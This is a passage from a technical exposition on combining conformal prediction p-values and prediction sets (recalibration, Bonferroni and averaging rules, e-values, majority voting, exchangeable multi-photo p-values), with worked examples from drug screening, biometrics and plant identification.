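The maximum p-value shows the overlap most clearly, since it excludes the true label only when all three models do. If the models were independent, this would happen at the 1% level for one compound in a million, or about 0.17 compounds per test set, but the measured average was 199.

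Combining the p-values by their mean or maximum kept errors within the allowed rate, but both rules left more compounds undecided than boosted trees did alone, so a company would have been better off using only the boosted trees.

### When independence is the problem

Linusson and colleagues averaged p-values from models of one type trained on different parts of the same data. With ten support vector machines, the true label's averages were close to uniform, as they should be. With ten random forests of only five trees each, the averages bunched up in the middle of the range. In both cases, each model's own p-values were uniform.

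The difference comes from how stable the models are. A support vector machine changes little when some of its training examples change, so the ten machines gave each new object similar ranks, and averaging them had little effect. Tiny forests vary a great deal from one training sample to the next, so their ranks were only loosely related. The average of many loosely related ranks seldom falls below 0.05, which makes the prediction sets needlessly large.

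Fisher's rule is thus too confident when the p-values are dependent, and the mean is too cautious when they are independent. Averaging also gains nothing when the p-values are identical. Linusson and colleagues also tried the median, which was cautious too, but less so than the mean. They tested two rules from the fusion article by Balasubramanian, Chakraborty and Panchanathan, one based on Fisher's and one on the normal distribution. Both made more errors than allowed at low error levels. The article had reported good calibration for a normal rule, but that result did not carry over to these data.

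### Recalibrating the combined value

Toccaceli and Gammerman's repair makes no attempt to model the dependence. It measures how the combined value behaves on compounds whose label is known. To test the label "active":

1. Take the calibration compounds that really are active. For each one, compute the three models' p-values for "active" and combine them, for example with Fisher's rule.
2. Compute the combined value of the new compound for "active" in the same way.
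3. Find the share of the calibration values that are no larger than the new one. This share is the corrected p-value.

The procedure for "inactive" is the same but uses inactive calibration compounds. Suppose that 43 of 1,300 active calibration compounds have a combined value of 0.01 or less, and that the new compound's combined value is 0.01. The corrected p-value is 43/1,300 ≈ 0.033. Fisher's rule would have excluded "active" at the 1% level, but the label is not excluded using the corrected p-value.

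The reasoning behind step 3 uses F, the true cumulative distribution function of the combined value for active compounds. For an active compound, F of the combined value is at most α only when that value is in the lowest α share of its distribution, which has probability at most α. The empirical distribution function, computed from the calibration compounds, estimates F.

The repair brought the error rates of Fisher's rule back to 1.0% and 5.0%. At the 1% level, the rule then left 135,880 compounds undecided, compared with 138,626 for boosted trees alone. Its advantage over boosted trees, the best single model, fell from about 27,300 compounds to about 2,700, so nine tenths of the original advantage had come from making more errors than allowed.

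A small gain remains after recalibration. The recalibrated rule gave the single label "active" to 627 of the 2,194 active compounds, compared with 598 for the support vector machine, the best single model on this count. It also gave that label to 1,655 of the roughly 166,600 inactive compounds, or about 1%. Because inactive compounds far outnumbered active ones, only 27% of the compounds with the single label "active" were active, although the error rate for each class was exactly as guaranteed.

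### A combined value is a nonconformity score

An empirical distribution function is only an estimate, so the argument above gives an approximate guarantee. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues, 2023) explicitly accounts for this estimation error in cases where experts disagree about the label, as dermatologists do about skin conditions. The method draws several plausible labels for each calibration example, computes a p-value for each draw and averages the p-values. Without further correction, this average guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α.

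They restore the guarantee by applying the same repair to a second part of the calibration data. To allow for estimation error, they add a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) to the empirical distribution function, where m is the number of examples in that second part and δ is the chance that the margin is too small. Coverage is then at least (1 − α)(1 − δ) for independent examples.

For a rare class, this margin is large. With m = 1,300 and δ = 0.01, it is 0.045, so no corrected p-value for "active" could be below 4.5%, and every prediction set at the 1% level would include "active".

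Ranking the new compound's combined value among the calibration values avoids the margin. Step 3 then counts the new compound itself and uses (1 + number of calibration values no larger than the new one)/(m + 1), which in the example gives 44/1,301 ≈ 0.034 instead of 0.033. This is the ordinary conformal p-value, with the negative of the combined value as the nonconformity score so that small combined values count as strange. The proof from split conformal prediction therefore applies, and it needs only exchangeability.

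Ranking the combined values makes most of the theory behind the combination rules unnecessary. Fisher's rule, with its chi-squared formula, puts compounds in the same order as the plain product of the p-values, so after ranking the two give identical prediction sets. The original p-values don't need to be valid. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow for invalid p-values when they recalibrate merged prediction sets.

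The exact guarantee requires a score function fixed without looking at the examples used for the final ranking. That function now includes the trained models, the calibration sets behind their p-values and any weights in the combination, so the user needs a second calibration set that was not used for any of these. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, prove the same principle for a different adjustment, which sets thresholds for classes without calibration examples. Their adjusted score may depend in any way on one group of calibration examples, as long as a separate group determines the final cutoff.

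Using a second calibration set is a problem for rare classes because it leaves fewer examples in each set. If a chip maker with nine known Trojans uses four for the models' p-values and five for the final ranking, the smallest possible p-value for "infected" rises from 0.1 to 1/6.

Toccaceli and Gammerman say the repair can use any sample from the same distribution other than the training and test sets. In their experiment the training, calibration and test sets used up all 468,798 compounds, so the recalibration apparently reused the calibration set. This did no visible harm to Fisher's rule, probably because it closely approximates a calculation whose guarantee is exact. That calculation adds the new compound to the 1,300 active ones, ranks all 1,301 under each model, combines each compound's three ranks and then ranks the combined values. If the new compound is active, the calculation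 treats all 1,301 alike, so the guarantee holds exactly without a second calibration set. Reusing the calibration set differs only in leaving the new compound out of the others' rankings, which changes each p-value by less than 0.001.

Recalibration has not always worked so well. Toccaceli and Gammerman mention that Linusson and colleagues got mixed results with a similar method. In Stutz and colleagues' tests on artificial data, the plain average already had about the right coverage because its p-values were strongly dependent. The extra split for recalibration only made coverage vary more.

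### Ranking compounds needs no repair

A laboratory that can test 200 compounds may not need prediction sets. It can sort the compounds by their p-value for "inactive" and test the 200 with the lowest values. The correction can create ties between combined p-values but otherwise preserves their order, and the miscalibration doesn't affect the list either.

Merging the models improved these lists in the larger study. When compounds were ranked by their p-value for "active", 76.4% of the top ten under Fisher's rule were truly active, against 72.0% for nearest neighbours, the best single model. For the top 200, the figures were 63.5% and 60.3%. Nearest neighbours had produced the weakest prediction sets of the three models at the 5% level, so the model that ranks compounds best need not produce the best prediction sets.

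The earlier study was less encouraging. The top 25 compounds included 15.85 active ones on average when ranked by a random forest alone, and 15.70 when Fisher's rule combined all three models. The two weaker models averaged 13.30 and 13.75 separately and 14.45 when merged, but the evidence for that gain was not conclusive.

### Learning how to combine

The classical rules combine the three p-values in the same way for every compound. But different models may be better for different kinds of molecule, so Toccaceli and Gammerman also trained combiners that use the compound's features. They used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict how much weight each model should have for a given compound, with a separate combiner for each label.

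Suppose the three models give a training compound p-values for "active" of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. If the compound is inactive, lower p-values are better, so the target weights are proportional to one minus each p-value (0.90, 0.70 and 0.40), which gives 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. If it is active, the "weighted" method makes the target weights proportional to the p-values themselves. The "reduced" method trains this combiner without active compounds, because favouring high p-values for them would push the distribution of their p-values away from uniform. With either method, the user can average the p-values using the predicted weights (a soft combination) or take the p-value of the model with the largest weight (a hard combination).

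On artificial data the idea worked well. The objects lay in three separate clusters, and each of three models had learned only one of them. The combiner learned which model to use where. On the IDH1 compounds, after recalibration, the results were:

| Combiner | Errors at 1% | Undecided at 1% | Errors at 5% | Undecided at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted, soft | 1.1% | 130,683 | 5.3% | 81,661 |
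| Weighted, hard | 1.5% | 86,379 | 6.1% | 36,616 |
| Reduced, soft | 1.0% | 137,704 | 5.0% | 101,310 |
| Reduced, hard | 1.0% | 139,472 | 5.0% | 107,075 |

The weighted hard combiner has a much higher error rate on active compounds, the class that matters, than on inactive ones. At the 1% level it labelled 245 of the 2,194 active compounds (11%) "inactive", and at the 5% level it mislabelled 559 (25%). Its error rates on inactive compounds were about 1.3% and 5.4%, and Toccaceli and Gammerman praise its performance on that class. Overall it looks like the best combiner because it leaves far fewer compounds undecided and makes only slightly too many errors.

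The likely cause is that the combiners were trained on the same 100,000 compounds that were used for calibration. With about 1,300 active compounds and 639,253 features, the logistic regression can nearly memorise which model gave each active calibration compound its highest p-value. Those compounds then get higher combined values than new active compounds do, so a new active compound ranks low against them and "active" drops out of its prediction set. Before recalibration, the weighted hard combiner erred on only 0.5% of all compounds at the 1% level, so it was recalibration that pushed its overall error rate above 1%.

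The reduced combiners support this explanation. The combiner for "active" never trained on active compounds, so it had not seen the active calibration compounds before the recalibration used them, and the error rates were 1.0% and 5.0%. Toccaceli and Gammerman suggest that the classes may also differ because the weighting did not fully compensate for the imbalance. The two explanations are compatible, since heavy weights on a few active compounds make them easier to memorise.

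The remedy is to train the combiner on labelled examples that the recalibration will not use. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) gives a version for hard combiners, which in effect choose one of several conformal predictors for each object. Its recalibration also applies the selection rule to the calibration examples and takes the cutoff from the resulting ranks. This guarantees coverage if the rule is independent of those examples. With separate training and calibration examples, the weighted hard combiner would probably lose much of its advantage, as Fisher's rule did. The reduced combiners, which kept to the error rate, left more compounds undecided than recalibrated Fisher did.

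Toccaceli (2019), in *Conformal predictor combination using Neyman–Pearson Lemma*, used a more principled method. The lemma identifies the test that most often rejects a false hypothesis for a given rate of wrongly rejecting true ones. To test "active" against "inactive", the method divides the frequency of a combination of model scores among inactive compounds by its frequency among active ones, and rejects "active" when this ratio is large. The ratio accounts for dependence between the scores because it uses their joint distribution.

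The ratio is hard to estimate from data. On artificial data with different levels of correlation between the scores, the method generally beat other ways of combining conformal predictors, provided the estimate was accurate and robust. The estimated ratio is itself a learned score, so it too needs labelled calibration examples that were not used to estimate it.

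## Merging rules that hold under any dependence

Recalibration worked on the IDH1 compounds because every calibration compound had a p-value from all three models. Many systems lack such examples. If one supplier calibrated the face model on its own recordings and another calibrated the voice model on different people, nobody knows how often both p-values are low for the same person. Statisticians have developed rules for this situation that combine individually valid p-values into a single valid one, however they depend on each other. A rule that stays valid under the worst possible dependence is too cautious under most other kinds, and the rules differ in how much statistical power they lose as a result.

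### Bonferroni and the averages

The Bonferroni rule, the simplest of these, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of modalities, k. Ana's p-values were 0.04 from the face and 0.20 from the voice, so her merged value is 2 × 0.04 = 0.08. She therefore stays in the prediction set at the 5% level, although Fisher's rule (0.047) and Stouffer's (0.033) excluded her.

The merged value is at most α only if at least one of the k p-values is at most α/k. For the true label, each p-value is that low with probability at most α/k, and the probability that at least one of k events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which here is α. This argument assumes nothing about how the p-values depend on each other. The factor k cannot be smaller in general. Suppose the voice p-value always equals the face p-value plus one half, wrapping around to 0 after 1. Both are uniform, but they are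 never low together, so the smaller one is at most 2.5% exactly 5% of the time.

For a rare class, the factor of 2 used to merge p-values from two modalities also limits how small the merged p-value can be. With n_y calibration examples of the class, it is at least 2/(n_y + 1), so excluding the label at the 5% level takes at least 39 examples instead of 19.

Averaging uses every p-value, but the mean of valid p-values need not be valid, as Vovk and Wang (2012) point out in *Combining p-values via averaging*. Suppose the voice p-value is 0.10 − f whenever the face p-value f is at most 0.10, and equals f otherwise. Both p-values are still uniform, yet their mean is exactly 0.05 in a tenth of all cases, so a nominal 5% error rate is really 10%. Ludger Rüschendorf proved in 1982 that the error rate can never exceed twice the nominal rate, so twice the mean is always valid. For Ana, this gives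 2 × 0.12 = 0.24.

We can show why by fixing a level α and giving each p-value p a score of 2 − 2p/α if p is below α and 0 otherwise.

1. The true label's p-value falls below α with probability at most α, and a uniform p-value in that range earns 1 point on average. Its expected score is therefore at most α.
2. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, whatever the dependence. So the average score over all modalities also has an expected value of at most α.
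3. If twice the mean p-value is at most α, the average of 2 − 2p/α is at least 1. Replacing negative terms by zero can only raise it, so the average score is at least 1.
4. A non-negative quantity with an expected value of α reaches 1 with probability at most α. This is Markov's inequality, and it completes the proof.

Other ways of awarding points lead to other rules. If a p-value below α scores −ln(p/α) points, it also earns 1 point on average. The average score across the p-values then reaches 1 whenever their geometric mean is at most α/e, so e times the geometric mean is a valid p-value. Vovk and Wang credit this result to Lutz Mattner. For Ana, the geometric mean is 0.089 and the merged value is 0.24. With few modalities, the factor can be smaller than e ≈ 2.72. It is 2 for two p-values, which lowers Ana's value to 0.18, and 2.52 for three. From five p-values on, the reduction is negligible.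 Much of this mathematics comes from finance, where a bank may know how large each of its risks is but not whether they will occur together.

With two modalities, the averages are no use. Twice the mean of two p-values is just their sum, which is never below twice the smaller one, and the same goes for twice the geometric mean. Things change with a third modality, such as the way a person walks:

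| Face, voice, gait | Bonferroni | Twice the mean | 2.52 × geometric mean | 1.5 × median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.001, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.003 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.015 |

The last column comes from a 1978 result by Bernhard Rüger, who showed that multiplying the j-th smallest of k p-values by k/j gives a valid p-value if j is chosen in advance. In 1983, Gerhard Hommel removed the need to choose j by taking the smallest of Rüger's k results and multiplying it by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which is 1.83 for three modalities.

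Vovk and Wang compared several rules in simulations, varying how many observations the tests shared and how strongly the rest were correlated. Bonferroni did very well when the tests were independent or moderately related, and the arithmetic mean did well when they were nearly identical. The geometric mean was good in most settings, especially with many tests. The maximum, which is valid without any correction, almost always did badly.

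### The lowest value a valid rule can give

Vovk, Wang and Wang (2020) prove in *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* that no rule can give Ana less than 0.08 if it treats the modalities alike.

Suppose a merging rule that is valid under any dependence gives the pair (0.04, 0.20) the value b. Lowering a p-value cannot raise the result, so the rule gives (0.04, 0.08) and (0.08, 0.04) at most b. Now suppose each of these two pairs occurs 4% of the time for the true label, and (1, 1) occurs otherwise. Each p-value is valid because it is at most 0.04 in 4% of cases and at most 0.08 in 8%. But the merged value is at most b in at least 8% of cases, so b must be at least 0.08, which is the value Bonferroni gives.

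A merging rule is admissible if no other valid rule gives results that are never larger and sometimes smaller. For two p-values, Bonferroni is the only admissible rule that treats both alike. The maximum can give a smaller result than Bonferroni. For example, if both p-values are 0.05, the maximum gives 0.05 and Bonferroni gives 0.10. However, the p-value from a single modality chosen beforehand is never larger than the maximum.

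More merging rules are available with three or more p-values. Vovk and colleagues show that every admissible rule whose result scales in proportion to its inputs comes from a points system like the one above, possibly with weights. The points must never increase with p/α, must be zero when p/α is above 1, and must have an area under their curve of at most 1. The merged p-value is the smallest α at which the average score reaches 1, which a computer can find by bisection.

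Using the points directly can give a much smaller merged p-value than the formula derived from them. In the last row of the table, twice the mean is 0.48 because the gait p-value is 0.70. At α = 0.04, the face and the voice get 1.5 points each and the gait gets none, so the average is exactly 1 and the merged p-value is 0.04. A p-value above α gets zero points however large it is, so one modality ruined by noise no longer dominates the result.

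Hommel's rule gains from the same treatment. With four modalities and α = 5%, the improved version divides the range from 0 to 0.024 into four steps of 0.006, gives a p-value in step m a credit of 1/m, and excludes the label when the credits add up to at least 1. P-values of 0.010, 0.016, 0.022 and 0.50 earn 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 1.08, so the label goes. Hommel's original formula gives 0.061 and keeps it. (Bonferroni gives 0.04 here, but only a user who had chosen it beforehand could use that value.)

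### Whether to exclude Ana

Ana's merged p-value is 0.033, 0.047, 0.08 or 0.24, depending on the rule. The two lowest values assume independence. If that assumption is false, a low merged value may be evidence against independence rather than against Ana, a point Vovk and colleagues make about merged tests in general. A user with no data on how the matches vary together can't tell which it is and should keep Ana as a candidate.

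When labelled recordings with both modalities are available, recalibration is usually better than Bonferroni or twice the mean, because it uses the measured dependence between the p-values instead of assuming the worst case. In the IDH1 experiment, taking the uncorrected minimum of three p-values at the 5% level, which is equivalent to Bonferroni at 15%, gave an error rate of 11.2%, about a quarter below the permitted 15%. Twice the mean was much more conservative, with an error rate of 1.1% at the 10% level.

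Adding the voice also weakened the case against Ana, since the face alone gave her a p-value of 0.04. A user who had decided beforehand to rely on the face alone could validly exclude her at the 5% level. Choosing the face after seeing both p-values amounts to using the uncorrected minimum, whose error rate can reach 10%.

### Why no constant rescues the product

*Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion* (Cella, 2026) proves that no constant factor makes the product of p-values valid under every form of dependence, as a factor of 2 does for their mean. The result matters for score fusion, where people often multiply scores. Cella works in possibility theory, which Balasubramanian's group had criticised for lacking calibrated errors, and aims to add the missing guarantee.

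Multiplying the product of p-values by a constant does not make it valid under every dependence. If two modalities always return the same p-value U, uniform under the null hypothesis, their product is U². For a constant c, cU² is at most α with probability √(α/c), which exceeds α whenever α is below 1/c. With c = 100, a nominal error rate of 0.01% becomes 0.1%. A larger constant only moves the failure to smaller levels. The proof for k modalities is the same, with a k-th root in place of the square root.

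Twice the square root of the product of two p-values, which is twice their geometric mean, is a valid p-value under any dependence, whereas no constant multiple of the product itself is. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) notes that the geometric mean leads to Fisher's rule when the p-values are independent. In Ana's case, the product of 0.008 corresponds to a p-value of 0.047 if the two modalities' p-values are independent, 0.089 if they are always equal, and 0.18 if their dependence is unknown.

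### Voting with prediction sets

Sometimes a supplier provides only a prediction set at one fixed level, without the p-values. The user can still combine the sets by majority vote, which keeps the labels found in more than half of them but guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α.

Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, trace this bound to Kuncheva and colleagues (2003) and Cherubin (2019). Their short proof again uses Markov's inequality. Each set misses the true label with probability at most α, so the expected share of sets that miss it is at most α. The vote fails only when this share is at least one half, so it fails with probability at most 2α. The bound is slightly better for an odd number of sets because they cannot tie. For example, merging three sets with 90% coverage guarantees at least 85% coverage.

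Three sets attain that bound if their errors come in pairs. Suppose exactly two of the three sets miss the true label in 15% of cases, with each pair doing so equally often, and all three contain it in the rest. Each set then errs 10% of the time, and the vote errs 15% of the time. The vote would err only 2.8% of the time if the errors were independent, and 10% if the sets were identical. Gasparin and Ramdas expect results near the worst case to be unusual but do not rule them out.

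The majority-vote set can also contain up to twice as many labels as the input sets do on average. For example, with nested sets of 10, 8 and 3 labels, the majority vote keeps 8 labels. Picking one of the three sets at random would give 7 labels on average and keep the full 1 − α coverage.

With two modalities, a majority means both, so the merged set drops Ana as soon as the face set excludes her, and merging two 95% sets guarantees only 90% coverage. The user can restore the 95% guarantee by asking each supplier for a 97.5% set and intersecting the two. This intersection is the Bonferroni rule, so it keeps Ana, whose face p-value of 0.04 is above 0.025. Lin (2026) works through this case in *Exact grid-free confidence-region computation from dependent p-value functions under arbitrary dependence* and shows that votes at adjusted levels reproduce Rüger's rules exactly.

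Randomization can also restore coverage of 1 − α. The user flips a fair coin to choose between reporting the intersection of the two sets and reporting their union. The intersection errs when at least one set errs, and the union errs when both do. The probabilities of these two events add up to the sum of the two sets' error rates, which is at most 2α, so the reported set errs with probability at most α. Gasparin and Ramdas recommend such randomized methods for automated pipelines but advise against them where a person is involved, since that person could rerun the procedure until they get the answer they want. A chip maker who has to explain why a circuit passed would also find it hard to defend a decision based on a coin flip.

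### Are p-values from different modalities exchangeable?

Stronger rules exist when the p-values are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint distribution. One such rule takes the mean of the first p-value, of the first two, of the first three and so on, and doubles the smallest of these running means. For p-values of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.70, in that order, this gives 0.02, while doubling the overall mean gives 0.48. Cella explains that the rule works because of a stronger form of Markov's inequality. For exchangeable quantities, the chance that any of the running averages reaches a threshold has the same upper bound as the chance that a single one of them does.

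The result depends on the order of the modalities, which the user has to fix before seeing the p-values. Starting with the 0.70 gives 0.48 again. All the gain comes from the order, because a rule that ignores order and is valid for exchangeable p-values is valid for all p-values. Shuffling the modalities at random makes any p-values exchangeable, and such a rule gives the same result after the shuffle. The limit of 0.08 for Ana therefore applies to these rules too.

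In *Combining evidence under dependence*, Gasparin (2025) identifies random data splitting as a source of exchangeable p-values. An analyst splits the same data several times into training and calibration parts, and the splits differ only by chance. In simulations with both strong and weak correlation, the exchangeable versions of the rules detected false hypotheses considerably more often than the originals.

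The face and voice p-values are each uniform for the true label, but swapping them can change their joint distribution, so they may not be exchangeable. Suppose the worst 1% of face matches come from people standing far away, whose voices are then also among the worst 10%, while the worst 1% of voice matches come from noisy rooms in which the face looks fine. This dependence is asymmetric, and there is no reason to expect symmetric dependence between two different sensors. Shuffling the p-values would make them exchangeable, but the combined value would then depend on the random order. Ana's would be 0.08 half the time and 0.24 otherwise, while Bonferroni always gives 0.08.

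Merging repeated splits does not always help. When Cella merged ten random splits of 500 observations, the splits already agreed closely, and averaging gave a less precise result than a single split. Merging helps when the sources differ, as modalities usually do.

### Unequal weights and unequal error budgets

If the face is usually more informative than the voice, weighting them equally wastes evidence. Vovk and Wang extend the mean to fixed weights that add up to 1. The factor is still 2 as long as no weight exceeds one half, and it falls to 1/w when the largest weight w is more than that. With a weight of 0.8 on the face, Ana's weighted mean is 0.072 and her merged value is 0.072/0.8 = 0.09. With a weight of 0.95, her merged value is 0.051, and with all the weight on the face it is the face's p-value, 0.04.

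*Improving Coverage in Combined Prediction Sets with Weighted p-values* (Wong, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses the same effect for prediction sets. Its coverage bound rises from 1 − 2α towards the 1 − α of an individual model, depending on how the weights are distributed. The paper also considers data-dependent weights, as in a mixture of experts, where a small gating network sets each model's weight for each input.

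Data-dependent weights need special care because each p-value is valid only on average over all inputs. Suppose half the recordings are made in dark rooms and half in noisy ones. In dark rooms, the true name's face p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and its voice p-value between 0.5 and 1. In noisy rooms, the ranges are swapped. Both p-values are uniform overall, but a gate that has learned to trust the face in dark rooms and the voice in noisy ones always picks the lower p-value, which doubles the error rate. Wong and colleagues derive a procedure that stays valid for finite samples even with data-dependent weights, and in their experiments with mixtures of experts the coverage adapted to the weights.

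A user can also divide the error level α among the modalities. Each modality produces a prediction set at its own share of α, and the merged set is the intersection. Because the shares add up to α, the merged set misses the true label with probability at most α, by the argument behind Bonferroni. With equal shares, this method is Bonferroni. If the face gets 4.5% and the voice 0.5%, for a total of 5%, the face's p-value of 0.04 is enough to exclude Ana. The voice, however, can then exclude a name only if it has at least 199 calibration examples.

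*Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces COLA, a method that chooses the shares of α that make the intersected sets smallest on average over the calibration examples. COLA can give all of α to a single score, which can amount to picking the best modality. Two complementary scores often do better, because each set grows only a little when its share shrinks, and their overlap can be much smaller than either set.

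The search uses the calibration examples but not the new object, so it breaks exchangeability, just as choosing the better of two models does. Xu and colleagues prove that the loss of coverage shrinks roughly like √(log(kn)/n) for k scores and n calibration examples. With two scores and 1,000 examples, that expression is 0.087 before any constant, which is already larger than a 5% error level. One variant restores the exact guarantee by choosing the shares on separate examples, and another does so by repeating the search for every candidate label. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on artificial and real data, COLA's sets were considerably smaller than those of competing methods.

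### Averaging e-values

Every proof so far has converted p-values into points whose expected value does not depend on how the modalities interact. E-values need no such conversion. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a hypothesis, with an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. By Markov's inequality, the e-value of a true hypothesis reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so a user can exclude a label at the 5% level when its e-value is 20 or more.

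The average of several e-values is also an e-value under any dependence, because its expected value is still at most 1. Unlike an average of p-values, it needs no factor of 2. *E-values* (2019) presents this as a main advantage over p-values. One divided by the average is a valid p-value, and according to *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023), no other non-randomized rule that treats all the e-values alike does better.

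*Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (Koning and van Meer, 2026) gives the standard form of a conformal e-value, which is the new object's score divided by the average score of all n + 1 examples, including the new one. If the examples are exchangeable, the n + 1 ratios formed this way, one per example, have the same expected value. The ratios always add up to n + 1, so that expected value is 1.

In the hardware Trojan example, which has nine calibration scores, the label "infected" had a score of 0.70 and a p-value of 0.2. The calibration scores add up to 2.15, so the average of all ten scores, including the 0.70, is 0.285. Dividing 0.70 by this average gives an e-value of 2.5. Its reciprocal is 0.41, about twice the p-value. At a 20% error level, the prediction set excludes "infected" if it is built from p-values but includes it if it is built from e-values.

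The choice of score matters much more for e-values than for p-values. Replacing each score s by the odds s/(1 − s) leaves every p-value unchanged, because p-values depend only on ranks, but it raises the e-value from 2.5 to 3.3. Vovk (2026) favours such scores in *Aggregation in conformal e-classification* because the odds against a label are the ideal choice when data are unlimited. Koning and van Meer report that other researchers also found the results highly sensitive to the score.

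An ordinary prediction set is equivalent to giving each label an e-value of 1/α if it is excluded and 0 otherwise. If two 95% sets disagree about Ana, her average e-value is (20 + 0)/2 = 10, which excludes her at the 10% level but not at 5%. This matches the majority vote's coverage guarantee of 1 − 2α. Koning and van Meer therefore propose reporting the e-values themselves, as a "fuzzy" set that excludes each label at its own level.

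Graded e-values have a drawback for a user who needs one crisp set at one level. Koning and van Meer show that the smallest sets on average correspond to two-valued e-values, so a graded e-value can match the best ordinary set but never beat it. They add that early forms of conformal prediction used e-values under another name, and that Vovk attributes the decline of e-values to p-values giving prediction sets more naturally.

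Vovk's simulations judge e-values by the average logarithm of the values for false labels, and averaging over several data splits improves this measure. The measure reflects accumulated evidence against false labels rather than the size of the prediction set. A false label with an e-value of 15 scores almost as well as one with 20, but at the 5% level only the label with 20 is excluded from the set. However, e-values keep their guarantee when aggregated. When p-value methods aggregate over data splits, the guaranteed bound on their error rate can double, although Vovk notes that their actual error rate typically stays the same.

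## Several photographs of one plant: combining p-values with a known distribution

Several photographs of one plant might permit a sharper rule for combining p-values than those that hold under any dependence. The photographs are repeated inputs from one modality, and a single classifier scores them all against a single calibration set, so the dependence among their p-values may be simple enough to work out exactly.

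Pl@ntNet, a service that names plants from users' pictures, accepts up to five images per request. According to *Single-species identification*, a page of its technical documentation, the images should all show the same individual plant, and extra images improve the results even when they show the same part of it. The way a system combines the images also matters. *LifeCLEF Plant Identification Task 2015*, by Goëau, Bonnet and Joly, describes a competition in which one team kept its network and raised its score from 0.563 to 0.633 by changing only the fusion step. A score of 1 means that the right species always comes first.

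A ranked list has no error rate, however. Fermanian and colleagues wanted prediction sets whose coverage holds for each species separately. The obvious method is to divide a species' calibration photographs into groups of five, average the scores in each group, and rank the new plant's average among the group averages. With 20 calibration photographs, this gives only four groups, which is too few for any set at the 10% level to leave the species out. In a test on artificial data, the method's sets shrank over the first few observations, then grew again as the number of groups fell.

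### Counting the possible rankings

Fermanian and colleagues assume that, for the true species, the scores of the new photographs are exchangeable with the species' calibration scores. If all the scores are sorted from worst fit to best, every ordering is then equally likely. With nine calibration photographs and two new ones, there are 11 scores, and the new photographs are equally likely to occupy any of the 55 possible pairs of positions. Their positions determine how many calibration photographs fit worse than each new one, and hence both p-values. With n calibration photographs and m new ones, the number of equally likely outcomes is the binomial coefficient "n + m choose m", whatever the classifier or the species.

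Both new photographs fit worse than all nine calibration photographs in one of the 55 outcomes, a probability of 0.018. If the two p-values were independent, the probability would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. It is higher because both p-values use the same calibration set.

The underlying result comes from *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, 2023), which describes it with an urn. The urn starts with n + 1 balls of different colours, one for each possible p-value. The colour of each ball drawn gives one photograph's p-value, and the ball is returned with another of the same colour before the next draw. In the example, the first draw gives the lowest p-value with probability 1/10 and the second repeats it with probability 2/11, so both photographs get the lowest p-value with probability 1/55.

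Their proof relies on the p-values depending only on the ranks of the n + m scores. Without ties, those ranks are in uniformly random order whether the scores are exchangeable or independent and identically distributed, so the p-values have the same joint distribution in both cases.

This is a real gain for rare species. With nine calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1 for one photograph, but the merged value can fall to 1/55 for two and to 1/2,002 for five. Stouffer's rule can also go below 0.1, but it assumes independence. This method instead assumes exchangeability, which is a strong assumption for photographs of one plant.

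### Simulating a threshold

Since the distribution is known, a user can choose almost any rule for judging a set of p-values and find its cutoff by simulation. One random draw of the true species' p-values takes four steps:

1. Draw m different whole numbers between 1 and n + m. These are the new photographs' positions in the joint ranking.
2. Sort them.
3. Subtract 1 from the smallest, 2 from the next, and so on. This leaves the number of calibration photographs ahead of each new one.
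4. Divide by n.

With nine calibration photographs and three new ones, the draw might be 5, 11 and 2. Sorting gives 2, 5 and 11, subtracting gives 1, 3 and 8, and the p-values are 0.11, 0.33 and 0.89. (This version omits the 1 that the usual formula adds for the new object. That does no harm, because the user computes the real and the simulated p-values in the same way.)

The rule scores the whole list of sorted p-values. One scoring function that Fermanian and colleagues tried measures the list's distance from the average list for the correct species, which for three photographs is 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The simulated list above is 0.26 away from this average, while a wrong species with p-values of 0, 0 and 0.11 is 0.85 away.

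To set the cutoff at α = 10%, the user simulates, say, 999 lists and takes the 100th largest distance. Any species whose list has a larger distance is excluded. The true species' list is one more draw from the same distribution, so the usual conformal argument guarantees coverage.

This example has 220 possible lists, and the rule excludes the 22 whose distance exceeds 0.61. Of these, 11 have p-values that are too low and 11 have p-values that are too high. The rule therefore also excludes a species if all three photographs fit it better than every calibration photograph did, which is a strange reason to reject it. Another of the scoring functions, the sum of the p-values, reacts only to low values. It excludes the same 11 low lists and five more, so it is the better choice against wrong species whose photographs fit badly.

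### A better voting threshold

The same distribution improves voting. To guarantee 90% coverage, an ordinary majority vote needs 95% sets. Marques (2023) proved in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* that the number of sets containing the true label follows a beta-binomial distribution. This is a binomial distribution whose success probability is random, because all the sets depend on one calibration sample. Fermanian and colleagues therefore use 90% sets and take the voting threshold from this distribution.

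Suppose a species has 19 calibration photographs and a user sends ten pictures. The chance that the true species is missing from at least four of the ten sets is 3.6%, and from at least three, 10.5%. So at a 10% error level, the rule can require seven votes out of ten. The ordinary vote requires five votes from larger sets, and would exclude the true species about once in 2,300 cases, although the error level allows once in ten.

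Treating the photographs as independent would replace the beta-binomial with a plain binomial distribution. The threshold would be easier to compute because it would no longer depend on the species, but in the example it would be eight votes and the error rate would rise to 10.5%. Fermanian and colleagues prove that the extra error is at most (m − 1) × min(1, αm)/(n_y + 1), where n_y is the species' number of calibration photographs. The bound is loose here, at 45 percentage points against an actual excess of half a point, but it shows that the shortcut adds little error when n_y is much larger than m.

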